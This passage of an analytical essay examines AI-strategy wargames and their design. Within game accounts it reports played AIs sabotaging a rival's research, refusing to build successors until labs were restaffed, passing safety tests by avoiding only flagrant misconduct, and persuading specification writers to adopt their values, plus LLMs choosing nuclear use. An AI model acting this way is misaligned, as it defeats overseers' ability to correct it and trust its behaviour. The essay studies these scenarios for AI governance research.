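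Participants describe other choices that a die roll would not have produced. In one exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, and they all declined to build smarter successors because they doubted they could control them. In another, the American AI refused to work on more capable systems until the AI labs put people it trusted in charge, although it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime.

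These refusals suggest that an AI that fears its own successor might slow a race that humans wouldn't. It is much less clear that a real system would refuse. It might reason, as companies do, that a competitor's AI will go ahead anyway. It might also be just clever enough to work out how to control its successor, and so have no reason to stop. But a more capable AI should be better at recognising the danger than the people who are rushing ahead now. The participant who described the American AI's refusal thought the game was unrealistic because it began with an optimistic mix of AI values. The decision of one person playing the AI can raise the possibility of refusal, but it is weak evidence of what a real AI would do.

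The human player is also a weak substitute for a superintelligence. Adler admits that a real one would probably think of better plans than any of his. The rules can partly compensate by stipulating that a hack works or that research takes a week, but the player is still limited to strategies that someone in the room has thought of. Such games therefore probably understate what a very capable AI could do with a given set of powers. They may also make the AI seem too much like a person, with a human fear of death and taste for intrigue.

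Kokotajlo (2023), in *The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)*, presents the reverse design, in which the players together act as a misaligned AI in the modern world and a game master controls the humans who oppose it. Several people scheming for a whole session will probably produce better plans than one person with 30 minutes a round. But the game master decides what all of human society notices and how it responds, just as the organisers do for the AI in Robot Insurgency. The game could help a security team imagine attacks, but it offers no independent evidence about whether a government would stop them.

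### Why persuasion decides so much

Thomas Kwa, who has played in two of the AI Futures exercises, thinks an AI in these games can effectively take over the world through persuasion quite early, when it is very good at it but not yet superhuman. Once AIs are capable enough, everyone with strategic influence needs an AI adviser, presumably because anyone without one falls behind. The AIs can then exploit any conflict between humans. For example, advisers in Washington and Beijing might each encourage their own side's worst suspicions, without needing to break into a computer or disobey an order.

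An AI can also use persuasion to get around a safeguard that looks sound. In one of Kwa's games, part of the AI's aim was to follow OpenAI's specification, the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave. Within that aim, the AI put principles such as human rights ahead of the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. An AI that follows such a document and accepts correction seems fairly safe, even if some of its other goals are bad. But if it can influence the people who write the specification, they may rewrite it to reflect the AI's own values, and the AI can then pursue those values while still following the specification.

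The labs' safety tests in that game missed the problem because they mostly looked for flagrant misconduct, which the AI would never have committed. It sought power within certain ethical limits. The lesson that a test can miss behavior it isn't designed to detect holds up well outside the game, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive AI will become.

An AI's persuasiveness is hard to represent fairly. If the AI's player has to convince the President's player by talking, the AI is only as persuasive as that person. If the facilitator rules that the President believes the AI, the organisers have decided how persuasive AI is, and a takeover by persuasion partly reflects that decision. The AI Futures Project says that its written scenario differs from *AI 2027* partly in assuming a larger role for AI persuasion and manipulation. In the written scenario, Agent-4 contacts leaders in several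 dozen countries and tells them that the United States shut it down because it refused to serve American dominance.

Kwa isn't sure that AIs will be as persuasive in real life as they are in the exercises, but he thinks it very possible that a future AI will both follow its specification and be highly persuasive. He suggests that developers should perhaps err towards systems that people can easily correct and that avoid undue influence over their users. He doesn't know of good tests for persuasion or power-seeking, because realistic test environments are hard to build. Without such tests, a wargame designer has little to base a persuasion rule on. The more solid part of the argument is that rival leaders may all come to depend on advice from a few AI systems, which could matter even if each system were no more persuasive than a good chief of staff.

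### One AI, four or a million

If people play the AI, the designer must also decide how many AIs there are. In Kwa's game, the AI's player ran several groups of AIs with different system prompts, and these groups often came into conflict. A critic of this design thinks one to four groups is far too few, and expects thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals. The critic thinks a future AI will get most of its goals from its system prompt and the software around it, while its training mostly sets limits on what it will do. Copies of one model with different instructions would then be different actors, even though they are equally intelligent.

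One of the organisers replied that the game did allow for thousands or millions of factions, but very few had any power. The AIs running in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same system prompt, with perhaps a few variants designed to work together towards the company's goals. These AIs made up 20% of all AIs at the start and a little over 50% at one point. The top five factions controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The organiser argued that, to a first approximation, the world contained one to four AI factions, plus many minor ones that could cause trouble and give warnings.

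Both sides accept that instructions can give identical models different goals, but they disagree about whether most computing power runs under a few sets of instructions or a great many. Suppose five companies own 90% of the computing power and use all of it for their own projects, with one set of instructions each. Five factions then hold 90%. If the companies instead rent out 60% of that power to customers who write their own instructions, they still own 90%, but the five factions hold only 36% (0.9 × 0.4) and everyone else's AIs hold 64%.

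A company racing to build a better AI has a reason to keep its computing power for research, and one that needs revenue has a reason to rent it out. The game had a phase for each situation. In the first, the public couldn't use the best model, and a single AI with nearly half of the world's computing power was far ahead of all the others. In the second, anyone could use the most advanced AI. The public's AIs didn't change the outcome much, though the organiser thinks they could have if a pause had happened. That seems right, since a pause fails if even a small faction breaks it. The 90% figure comes from one game, so it doesn't show that power over real AI will be as concentrated.

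If training has given a model a hidden goal, every copy has that goal, whatever the customer's instructions say. A million rented copies would then be a single faction, even if they looked like separate actors, and the sensible number of AI roles in a wargame would be the number of separately trained models.

The number of AI actors can also change during play. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and the Chinese model Deep-1 combine into something like a merged company, made up of hundreds of thousands of copies of both, so that neither can betray the other. A game could explore this prediction, but only if different people play the two models. One person playing every AI can merge them without any negotiation, and the AIs don't have to trust each other. Two players with separately drawn goals would have to negotiate the merger and might fail.

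### What the evidence on real models supports

The obvious way to avoid a human's limitations is to have a language model play the AI, as in the AI Futures Project's proposed online version. Such a game could run hundreds of times, which no conference room can match. (Organisers have also begun to try AI systems in human roles, as in the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), where one played a hostile state.)

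A model playing the AI can be told to act as a misaligned superintelligence. It will then probably draw on the many stories about such machines in its training data, and the game tests how well it acts the part. The model can instead be given ordinary work inside the simulated company, with a chance to deceive the players or resist them. This tests how the model itself behaves, so it is more informative about that model, provided the model doesn't treat the situation as a game. Most AI strategy wargames are about a much more capable successor, and neither version can show how that successor would behave.

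Research on the behaviour of real systems gives designers limited guidance. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control (2026)* notes that recent studies have identified behaviours that may be precursors to losing control of an AI. Researchers have mostly studied these as single observations in specific scenarios, or as separate components of the problem. They do not yet know which combination of these behaviours would mean that a system is close to escaping control, and which are isolated failures in one test setting. Loss of control can also be fully observed only after it has happened.

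This evidence is enough to justify including an AI that undermines its overseers in a game, but not enough to determine how often it should do so. Drawing the AI's goals at random reflects this uncertainty better than scripting it to always rebel or writing rules under which it never makes a choice, though designers still have to guess the odds of each goal.

The framework also analyses loss of control through parallels with the conditions that lead people to do harm, while acknowledging that AI systems are not human actors. If those parallels hold, they support having a person play the AI rather than using dice to decide its actions, because a person can respond to motive and opportunity.

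The best representation also depends on how advanced the AI is at each point in the game. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* summarises Joseph Carlsmith's argument about the dangers of power-seeking AI, which concerns systems with three properties: advanced capabilities, the ability to make and carry out plans, and awareness of their strategic situation. A technology tree represents only the first. This may be adequate in the early turns, as long as the AIs mostly do what their operators ask and a die roll or an inject can supply the occasional failure. Once the AI is planning research and advising presidents, the other two properties matter more, and a person should play it.

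A game covering ten to fourteen years could start with AI as a resource and assign a player to it partway through. That player would inherit the consequences of the human teams' earlier decisions, including what safety research they skipped and which systems they connected the AI to. The designer would have to choose the turn for this change in advance or tie it to a level on the technology tree. Either choice would rest on an assumption about when AI becomes an actor, but the assumption would be written down, so players could dispute it.

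## The goals written into each role

In the AI Futures Project's exercises, the AI's goals are drawn at random, but the organisers choose the goals of the human roles. In a role brief, the organisers can tell a president to fear an AI takeover or to care mainly about beating China, or they can let the player decide. A few such lines can matter as much as the list of actors, because two games with much the same actors can end in opposite ways when the organisers shift one attitude from Washington to Beijing.

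### Plan A and Optimal China

Thomas Kwa's two games differed in roughly this way. The first resembled Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. The US executive was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the organisers expect a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

In the second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It considered both an existential catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe acted roughly as the organisers expect them to in reality. This time the AIs won easily.

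Kwa attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and more influence over other countries. If talks fail, China would probably lose the race and the United States would win it, at some risk that the AI takes over. So when a worried US government proposes a pause, China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. But a worried China has little to offer an American government that is ahead and doesn't care much about takeover, even if China leads on safety and puts everything into closing the computing gap.

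Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the United States would win the race 80% of the time if no AI took over. Each government cares only about its own share of the future, and gets nothing if it loses the race or an AI takes over. A worried government puts the risk of takeover at 50% and an unworried one at 10%. A deal removes that risk and divides the future between the two governments, so each accepts any share larger than its fallback, which is the share it expects from racing.

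| Game | What the US expects from racing | The least China will accept | US shares that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried US, unworried China | 0.5 × 80% = 40% | 0.9 × 20% = 18% | 40% to 82% |
| Unworried US, worried China | 0.9 × 80% = 72% | 0.5 × 20% = 10% | 72% to 90% |
| The same, but China insists on 40% | 72% | 40% | None |

A government that worries more will settle for less, so the possible deals shift in its rival's favour. But worry alone doesn't prevent a deal. In the second row, China could still get one by accepting between 10% and 28%. The deal disappears only when China refuses to be the junior partner, and the brief for Optimal China seems to have demanded something like that by making American dominance unacceptable. Kwa mentions no matching demand in the American brief for the other game. If there was none, the two briefs were not mirror images, and the extra line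 in China's may have done as much damage as its weak position. (The sums also assume that both sides would keep the deal, which an unworried US government might doubt.)

China's position worsened because it could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal. They were afraid to oppose the United States. Kwa doesn't list Brazil among the roles, so the facilitator probably decided that it was afraid. Someone playing Brazil might have asked what China would offer for its support.

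The American lead in computing power was less secure than this explanation suggests. At one point in Optimal China, non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's stock of computing power. That made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, more important. For example, if the stock had equalled 24 months of Taiwanese production and the strikes had destroyed three quarters of it, one month's production would have risen from about 4% of the stock to about 17%. China might be able to threaten that supply to open talks about safety, though threatening Taiwan would be dangerous.

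Two games are too few to show that the change of brief caused the change of result. If humans had an even chance in both versions, one game of each would still produce these results a quarter of the time. Kwa was in both games, but most of the other players were probably different, and the AI goals were drawn separately for each game. Optimal China began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left Beijing little time to build a coalition or catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks China could have played more aggressively. If he is right, the result was partly due to a cautious player. The bargaining explanation is plausible even without the games, though, and the contrast between their results is a good reason to run both versions again, with China pushing for a deal from the first turn.

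### A new objective for Red

A border-crisis wargame played by language models offers a somewhat cleaner comparison. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a confrontation between Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing dispute. In the first version, the models set their own agendas and avoided war over several turns, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for battlefield use, and the two states again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons.

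The result matters because of a better-known study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that, across the 21 games, the models never chose any of the eight de-escalation options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

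Payne thinks the cause lies in the models themselves. In an essay for War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame training data that contains much more writing about deterrence and coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson suggest the cause may be the objectives a game gives its players.

League and Dawson's evidence for this is thin. They ran each version just a few times, and they give neither an exact count nor the number of runs that ended in nuclear use. Unlike Payne's players, theirs had no assigned goals at first and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered. But if players wrote their own moves in both the second and third versions, the menu can't explain the different results between those two. They also don't say whether Red kept its extra weapons in the third version. If it did, the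 objective may lead to nuclear use only when Red has extra weapons.

The objective didn't mention nuclear weapons. It probably had this effect because it made a stalemate count as a failure. A Red that sets its own agenda can treat a quiet border as a success, but one that must settle the dispute on its own terms is failing for as long as the dispute continues. Role briefs in an AI game can have the same effect with milder wording. A US team that must keep its lead over China will see a treaty that lets China catch up as a defeat, no matter how much safer the treaty makes everyone.

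League and Dawson propose an experiment that would separate the explanations. It would use one fixed version of one model and one scenario, and vary both the type of move and the source of the goals. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. With 400 runs, each of the four combinations would get 100, and the margin of error on each rate would be about ten percentage points or less, easily precise enough to tell near-universal nuclear use from occasional use. Human players might not follow an objective as literally as a model does, so the effect could be smaller in a game played by people.

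### How a team wins Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, the goals are part of the rules. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides for players, gives two ways for a team to win and two ways for everyone to lose:

- A team wins if one of its powers (hard, soft, cyber or budget) is three points above the next highest and stays there for a full turn.
- A team wins if it safely develops a transformative technology. This can be AGI or "comprehensive AI services", a collection of AI services that is transformative without being a single agent with goals.
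- Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero.
- Everyone loses if anyone develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures.

The free-form games had no such rules. The designers formalised them for the online version, which entered testing in 2020, so the rules applied to the 43 games on which the twelve storylines are based.

The rule about powers rewards a team for its lead over rivals. A team with 7 points of cyber power wins if its closest rival has 4 but not if the rival has 5, so hacking the rival can be as useful as building its own strength. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that states often try to accumulate soft, hard or cyber power because these are win conditions. They also observe that large gaps between American and Chinese hard or cyber power, which the rules reward teams for creating, are destabilising and make safe deployment less likely.

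In almost every game, at least one team champions AI safety. The facilitators suspect that this sometimes reflects the players' own views and is sometimes a cynical play for soft power.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider deception unsurprising in a zero-sum game, and add in a note that their game, Intelligence Rising, is "implicitly zero sum, not explicitly". In a strictly zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the others lose. Intelligence Rising doesn't fit that definition, because all the teams can lose together, and two teams can both deploy safe systems on the last turn. But players can easily treat it as zero-sum, because the rules don't specify how good or bad it is to survive without winning.

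That missing value can decide whether a team deploys a risky AI. Count a win as 1, a collective loss as 0 and survival without a win as *v*. Suppose a team's own system is safe with probability *s*, and a rival will certainly deploy a system that is safe with probability *t*:

1. If the team deploys, it wins only if both systems are safe, so it can expect *s* × *t*.
2. If it waits, it survives only if the rival's system is safe, so it can expect *v* × *t*.
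3. It should therefore deploy whenever *s* is greater than *v*.

The rival's safety, *t*, does not affect the decision. A player who values second place at 0.2 should deploy a system with a 25% chance of being safe, while one who values it at 0.9 should hold back a system with an 85% chance. The usual argument for haste, that the other side will deploy anyway, holds only if the other side's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. No team in the 43 games delayed its final deployment over safety, as one would expect if players saw little value in coming second.

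The facilitators' observations fit this. They report that the team in second place often felt justified in attacking because it saw its rival's deployment as a threat to its existence. They came to believe that good outcomes often require an agreement that lets states with opposed forms of government keep their autonomy and values afterwards. In the sums above, such an agreement raises *v*. This is one of the more useful ideas from the game, and it doesn't depend on how often anyone attacked.

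The rules also give no credit for a lasting pause. If all four teams agreed not to build transformative AI and kept their word until the final round, no team would lose, but a team would win only if it had a large lead in one of its powers. A real government might consider such a decade a great success. The game lasts only four to six rounds, so a team can't count on pausing first and winning later.

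There are reasons not to give the victory conditions too much weight. The slides also ask players to act as their character might, which gives them grounds to ignore the scoring. The rules don't penalise cooperation, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that nationalisation combined with international agreements offers the best chance of meeting the win conditions. Real companies and governments may also want to win, much as the rules describe. CSER describes the game as one between teams with conflicting objectives in a highly competitive environment, so players can see that rivalry is a premise.

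The facilitators say that the game helped them better understand the motives of governments and AI developers, and led them to conclude that changing incentives matters more than providing information or lobbying. They may well be right, but the designers wrote many of the incentives that players responded to. A version of the game whose briefs stated what second place is worth would at least show how much of the racing depends on that value.

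### From the exercises to AI 2040

Few AI exercises have a more visible route to policymakers than those of the AI Futures Project. Rodriguez and Cox report that *AI 2027*, which drew on these exercises, had millions of readers, including US Vice President Vance. *AI 2040* followed in July 2026, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to a column about the plan by the company TIMEWELL.

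*AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and delay it until 2040. Under the plan, AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and each side can check what the other is doing with its chips. The introduction lists tabletop exercises among the influences on the plan, along with conversations with company experts, experience at OpenAI, and discussions with policymakers and national security experts. It doesn't say what the exercises showed, so readers can't tell whether they exposed a flaw that the authors fixed or only made the authors more confident in what they already believed.

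It is clearer how the plan assumes each country will behave. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains that America is wise and foresighted "by narrative fiat" and makes only good choices. Other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when they have reason to. China accepts the deal because it shares some of America's fears and because it is losing and would be better off with an enforced tie. These assumptions are close to the two role briefs in the game that Kwa's humans won, where China agreed for the same reason.

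An exercise with these briefs can test whether China would accept the deal and whether the pause would survive cheating, but it can't test whether Washington would make the offer. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington's willingness is the plan's weakest point. Under the plan, China gets access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. These concessions are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington, but Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

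The earlier sums show roughly how worried an American government would have to be to accept an equal share. If it expected an 80% chance of winning the race provided there was no takeover, it would have to put the risk of takeover above 37.5%, since 62.5% × 80% is 50%. If it put the risk at 20%, it would hold out for a 64% share. The plan's American brief therefore has to tell the player to treat the risk as high and be willing to act on it.

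The plan also assumes that the government would leave AI development with private companies. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post doubts that a government that believed superintelligence was so dangerous would do that, and expects it to take over the companies. Players in Intelligence Rising often tried something similar near the end of the game. Designers who write a wise president into a role may disagree about whether that president would nationalise OpenAI.

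Plan A assumes that America acts wisely, which is reasonable because the plan is a recommendation. To find out whether a recommendation would work, it makes sense to assume that the people receiving it follow it, and then see how everyone else responds. Only the plan's later effects are meant as predictions. According to TIMEWELL, Plan A's authors put the chance of it happening at 3% to 15%, so the American brief is hardly meant as a forecast.

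The defence is weaker for a plan that depends on the same wisdom for eleven years. The United States will hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. An exercise could have the US player act as a worried president until the 2032 election, then roll a die to decide whether the next president is worried too. China's player should know about the roll from the start, because Beijing would have to decide in 2029 how much to give up for an agreement that the next president might abandon.

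## Who plays the roles: officials, enthusiasts and language models

A role brief can tell a player to act as a worried president, but the player still has to work out what such a president would say or concede to Beijing. A game can therefore mislead even when its designers choose the right actors and give them sensible goals. In Intelligence Rising, for example, the US team had to change character immediately when the election roll replaced a Democratic president with a Republican. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players weren't good at this.

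Some players misplay a role because they know too little about it, and others substitute their own aims without saying so. A player who knows the role well can still act differently from someone who really holds it, because nothing real is at stake. A longer brief can teach players what the Treasury knows and wants, but it can't make them care about the bond market as Treasury officials do.

Running more games will average out many of the mistakes that vary from game to game. But if most players come from the same circles, they will tend to make the same mistakes, even across forty games.

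### Who has played so far

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 Intelligence Rising games. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of whose members consider advanced AI one of the world's gravest dangers. Existing groups arranged the other 38 for their members. Seven were for think tanks or other non-profit organisations, seven for university courses, six for training courses outside universities, six for student groups, four for AI companies, three for academic groups, two for insurers and three for others. Courses and student groups therefore account for half of the 38. Government is not one of the categories, though former officials have played at least once, in the Paris session that TIME described.

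At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. In at least ten, most of the players already worked in the field, and in another 15 most were training to join it. The facilitators think this made the players' actions more realistic. That seems right for the company teams, since people who work at an AI lab know how their colleagues argue about a release. But someone can know a lot about AI without knowing how a president weighs it against other concerns, such as inflation or a difficult ally.

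People who choose a career in AI governance tend to think that AI matters a great deal, so it is unsurprising that such players produced a champion of AI safety in almost every game. A group of finance ministers might not have produced one.

The facilitators also noticed that players with technical training concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance and markets. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, players tended to spend the first turns worrying about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. Later groups arrived knowing more about AI risk, so a trend across the four years of games could come from changes in the players rather than from the game.

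Players often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators can't tell whether this was good judgement about markets or a failure of imagination, and they point out that the East India Company once held extraordinary power. Players with similar backgrounds can't find out which it was by playing again.

RAND's four Robot Insurgency groups were more varied. The table, based on figures from Smith and colleagues, counts current and former officials as government players. "Principals" are the most senior of these officials, and "analysts" come from RAND and other research organisations.

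| Run | Government principals | Government staff | Analysts | All players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 11 |

Analysts filled 33 of the 50 seats and principals only seven. Except for the fourth run, then, when the after-action report describes what "participants" wanted, it mostly means what researchers wanted while playing officials. In two of the runs, principals played posts they had direct experience with.

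This variety lends weight to the points on which all four groups agreed, such as the need to shut down infected machines. A group of eleven officials and a group with one official among twelve players reached the same conclusions, so these probably don't depend on the players' jobs, though they may depend on the organisers' questions. The report would be even more useful if it named the groups that raised each of the less common issues, such as the public's reaction, so that readers could see whether officials or analysts tended to think of them.

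RAND's way of recruiting officials also favoured people with an interest in AI. The team looked first for those whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy, then widened the search to agencies with national security responsibilities, people whom invitees or RAND's experts recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in the subject. This is a reasonable way to recruit useful participants, but in a real emergency officials such as the Treasury Secretary will attend even if they have never shown an interest in AI, and they may have to spend the start of the meeting learning what an AI agent is.

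RAND's players represent their posts only loosely, so a former deputy secretary can offer a personal opinion that the State Department would never endorse. This helps with collecting ideas, but makes it harder to tell whether an objection reflects the department's interests or the player's own views.

### What Western players make of China

Twenty-one of the Intelligence Rising games took place in the UK, seven in the United States, six in Belgium, Sweden and France, and one in Singapore. The other eight were fully remote. None took place in China, and the players were mostly young, well-educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, many of whom were less at ease in Chinese roles.

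Players in the Chinese government role tended to put safety first. They used research capacity to make AI safe, or had Tencent do so, and raised AI safety with American companies. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, when China won, the teams had often also reduced the safety risks as much as possible. The technology companies behaved more irresponsibly than either government, especially towards the end.

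The obvious explanation is projection. A player who worries about AI and knows little about Chinese politics has little reason to give China's leaders any other concern. Players are more familiar with the elections, lobbyists and party rivalries that American leaders face, and may act on those pressures rather than on their own opinions.

But projection can't be the only explanation. People from the same circles also played the technology companies, and they didn't make those companies careful. They seem to have set their own views aside when they had a clear picture of how the actor behaves and the rules rewarded that behaviour. Projection probably matters most when players can't picture a role well, as many couldn't with China.

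The rules also gave China's team more room for safety research by sparing it an election roll and making nationalisation easier. The players may also have been right, since a ruling party that values control has a strong reason to fear a technology that nobody controls.

If players were projecting their own views, Chinese teams made up of insurers should care less about AI safety than those made up of effective altruists, but if the rules were responsible, the two groups should behave much alike. Two games for insurers and five at conferences are too few for that comparison. A better check would be to have specialists on Chinese politics, or former Chinese officials, play the same role.

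For now, China's caution in these games is good evidence of what Westerners interested in AI can imagine Beijing doing, but very weak evidence about Beijing itself. The facilitators report that players became more confident in portraying the different actors over the years, but confidence could grow just as easily if everybody had learned the same caricature.

### Would officials decide differently?

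Experiments give less support than one might expect to the view that only senior officials should play senior officials. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. Kertzer concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Elites and the public did differ in their attitudes to foreign policy, but many of those gaps came from basic differences in the groups' make-up rather than from the elites' expertise.

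However, Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World in Political Science, Military Affairs, and International Relations?*, gave students and military officers the same counterterrorism problem and found significant differences between the two groups.

How well students can stand in for officials depends on whether a wargame's finding is about the effect of a change or about how often players do something. Suppose adding inspections to a treaty raises the share of students who would sign it from 20% to 40%, and the share of officials from 50% to 70%. The effect is 20 percentage points in both groups, so a game played by students would correctly show that inspections help, but it would underestimate how often officials sign by 30 points. Kertzer's pooled experiments are mostly about effects, whereas the findings of AI wargames are mostly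 about how often teams do things such as race, defect or cooperate.

Many of the pooled experiments also asked individuals to respond to a short description of a situation, which is quite different from bargaining in a team for four hours. RAND's four runs are closer to a real wargame, but only one group consisted entirely of officials.

### ChatGPT as the Kremlin

Organisers can rarely invite the people who run a rival state. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials of any kind are hard to recruit and that Chinese or Russian nationals are harder still. It proposes training language models to play these roles.

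George Mason University's National Security Institute tried a simple version of this in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced a crisis in which Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. An off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT played Russia for five turns. Its instructions weighted Russian priorities and institutions, and penalised escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

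The model played Russia capably. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, Russia sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the inspection look like aggression. These moves split the attachés between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the public argument.

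The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia then judged how realistically the model had played Russia. They recognised the mixture of deniable operations, legal claims and economic pressure, but found the model too logical and measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat, tried personal pressure between heads of state or reacted out of proportion to a humiliation. Its ministries also worked together smoothly, whereas real Russian operations suffer from poor logistics, corruption and bad information. Some of its moves rested on factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland.

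The institute attributes the model's restraint partly to its training text and partly to the escalation penalty, which rewarded caution. The instructions described Russia as a set of institutions and gave Vladimir Putin's regime the most weight, but did not mention Putin's own appetite for risk. One trial therefore can't show whether the model or its brief was at fault. A human expert with the same brief might have supplied Putin's temperament from memory, as the organisers had hoped the model would supply Russia's practical constraints.

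Reviewers who watch a finished game can judge only whether the play was plausible, and these reviewers disagreed about that on some points. The institute accepts that an AI adversary's accuracy remains difficult to validate. The accuracy of a human who plays Russia is also difficult to validate, but people seem to demand evidence of it less often.

### Pacifists and sociopaths

The exercise had no human team playing Russia for comparison. An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compares models with people much more closely. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts and put them in 48 teams. The teams advised a US President during a standoff near Taiwan between an American carrier group and a crowd of small Chinese militia boats. They first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

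The OpenAI models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game separately. In each simulated game, the model wrote a conversation among six imaginary experts and then chose the team's actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so on this measure the more capable models were less like the human experts.

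Lamparth and colleagues also varied the descriptions of the imaginary players. Changing their age, gender or profession made no significant difference to what the teams did, and neither did describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or everyone as an aggressive sociopath.

The models did respond to their orders. When the briefing included the President's three priorities, which put the lives of American service members first, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats. The role affected the models' choices, but the character of the person playing it did not. Adding a hawkish general and a dovish diplomat to such a team would not have changed its decisions.

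The imaginary experts also hardly ever argued. They made short statements and agreed with one another, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". It would be a serious flaw in a RAND-style game, where disagreement between departments is much of what the organisers hope to see.

These models are now several generations old, and using one model to write every part may have made the players agree even more. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to hold better discussions, and thought that a separately trained model for each player might respond more to the player's background. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how well current models can argue. They are more useful for showing that organisers should check whether changing a simulated player's personality changes its decisions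 before they trust the simulation.

### Many players or one player many times

Model players are attractive partly because they can repeat a game many times. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system that lets them do this with text-based wargames. One of its first trials was a tabletop exercise about an AI incident. *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and argued that models are rapidly approaching expert human ability in strategic planning. CSIS expects models to be able to mirror differences between groups of people. If so, an organiser could fill a table with a cautious general, an ambitious minister and a nervous chief executive in a few minutes.

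Recent research gives reasons to doubt the last step. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that the average answer from artificial survey respondents can resemble the human average even when the variation between people and the patterns within subgroups are wrong. Adding detail to each character may not solve this, since *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer personas fail to reproduce individual people.

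A language model can match officials' average choice in one round of a game and still produce very different results over several rounds. Suppose that half of all officials would renew a pause in AI development with probability 0.9 each round, and the other half with probability 0.1. A model that renews it with probability 0.5 matches their average in the first round. But the pause lasts four rounds in 33% of the officials' games (0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴) and in only 6% of the model's (0.5⁴). The results differ because an official who renews the pause once will probably renew it again, whereas the model's chance of renewing it stays at 0.5 whatever it chose before.

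Lamparth and colleagues measured something close to this. Of the human teams that chose aggressive actions in the first move, 94% did so again in the second, while 65% of the teams that began with de-escalatory actions turned to aggressive ones. This 29-point gap suggests that some teams were more hawkish than others. The gap was 26 points for GPT-4, but only 13 for GPT-3.5 and 14 for GPT-4o. The margins of error are wide, and GPT-4's gap was nearly as large as the humans', so language models don't inevitably flatten the differences between teams, but each model needs to be checked.

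Organisers could get more variety by using models from different companies. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne's study of nuclear crises, describes his earlier work with Alloui-Cros on nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated games of cooperation and betrayal. Google's Gemini was ruthless, OpenAI's models cooperated even when this was disastrous for them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponents. Payne found striking parallels with this behaviour in the newer models that played the nuclear crises.

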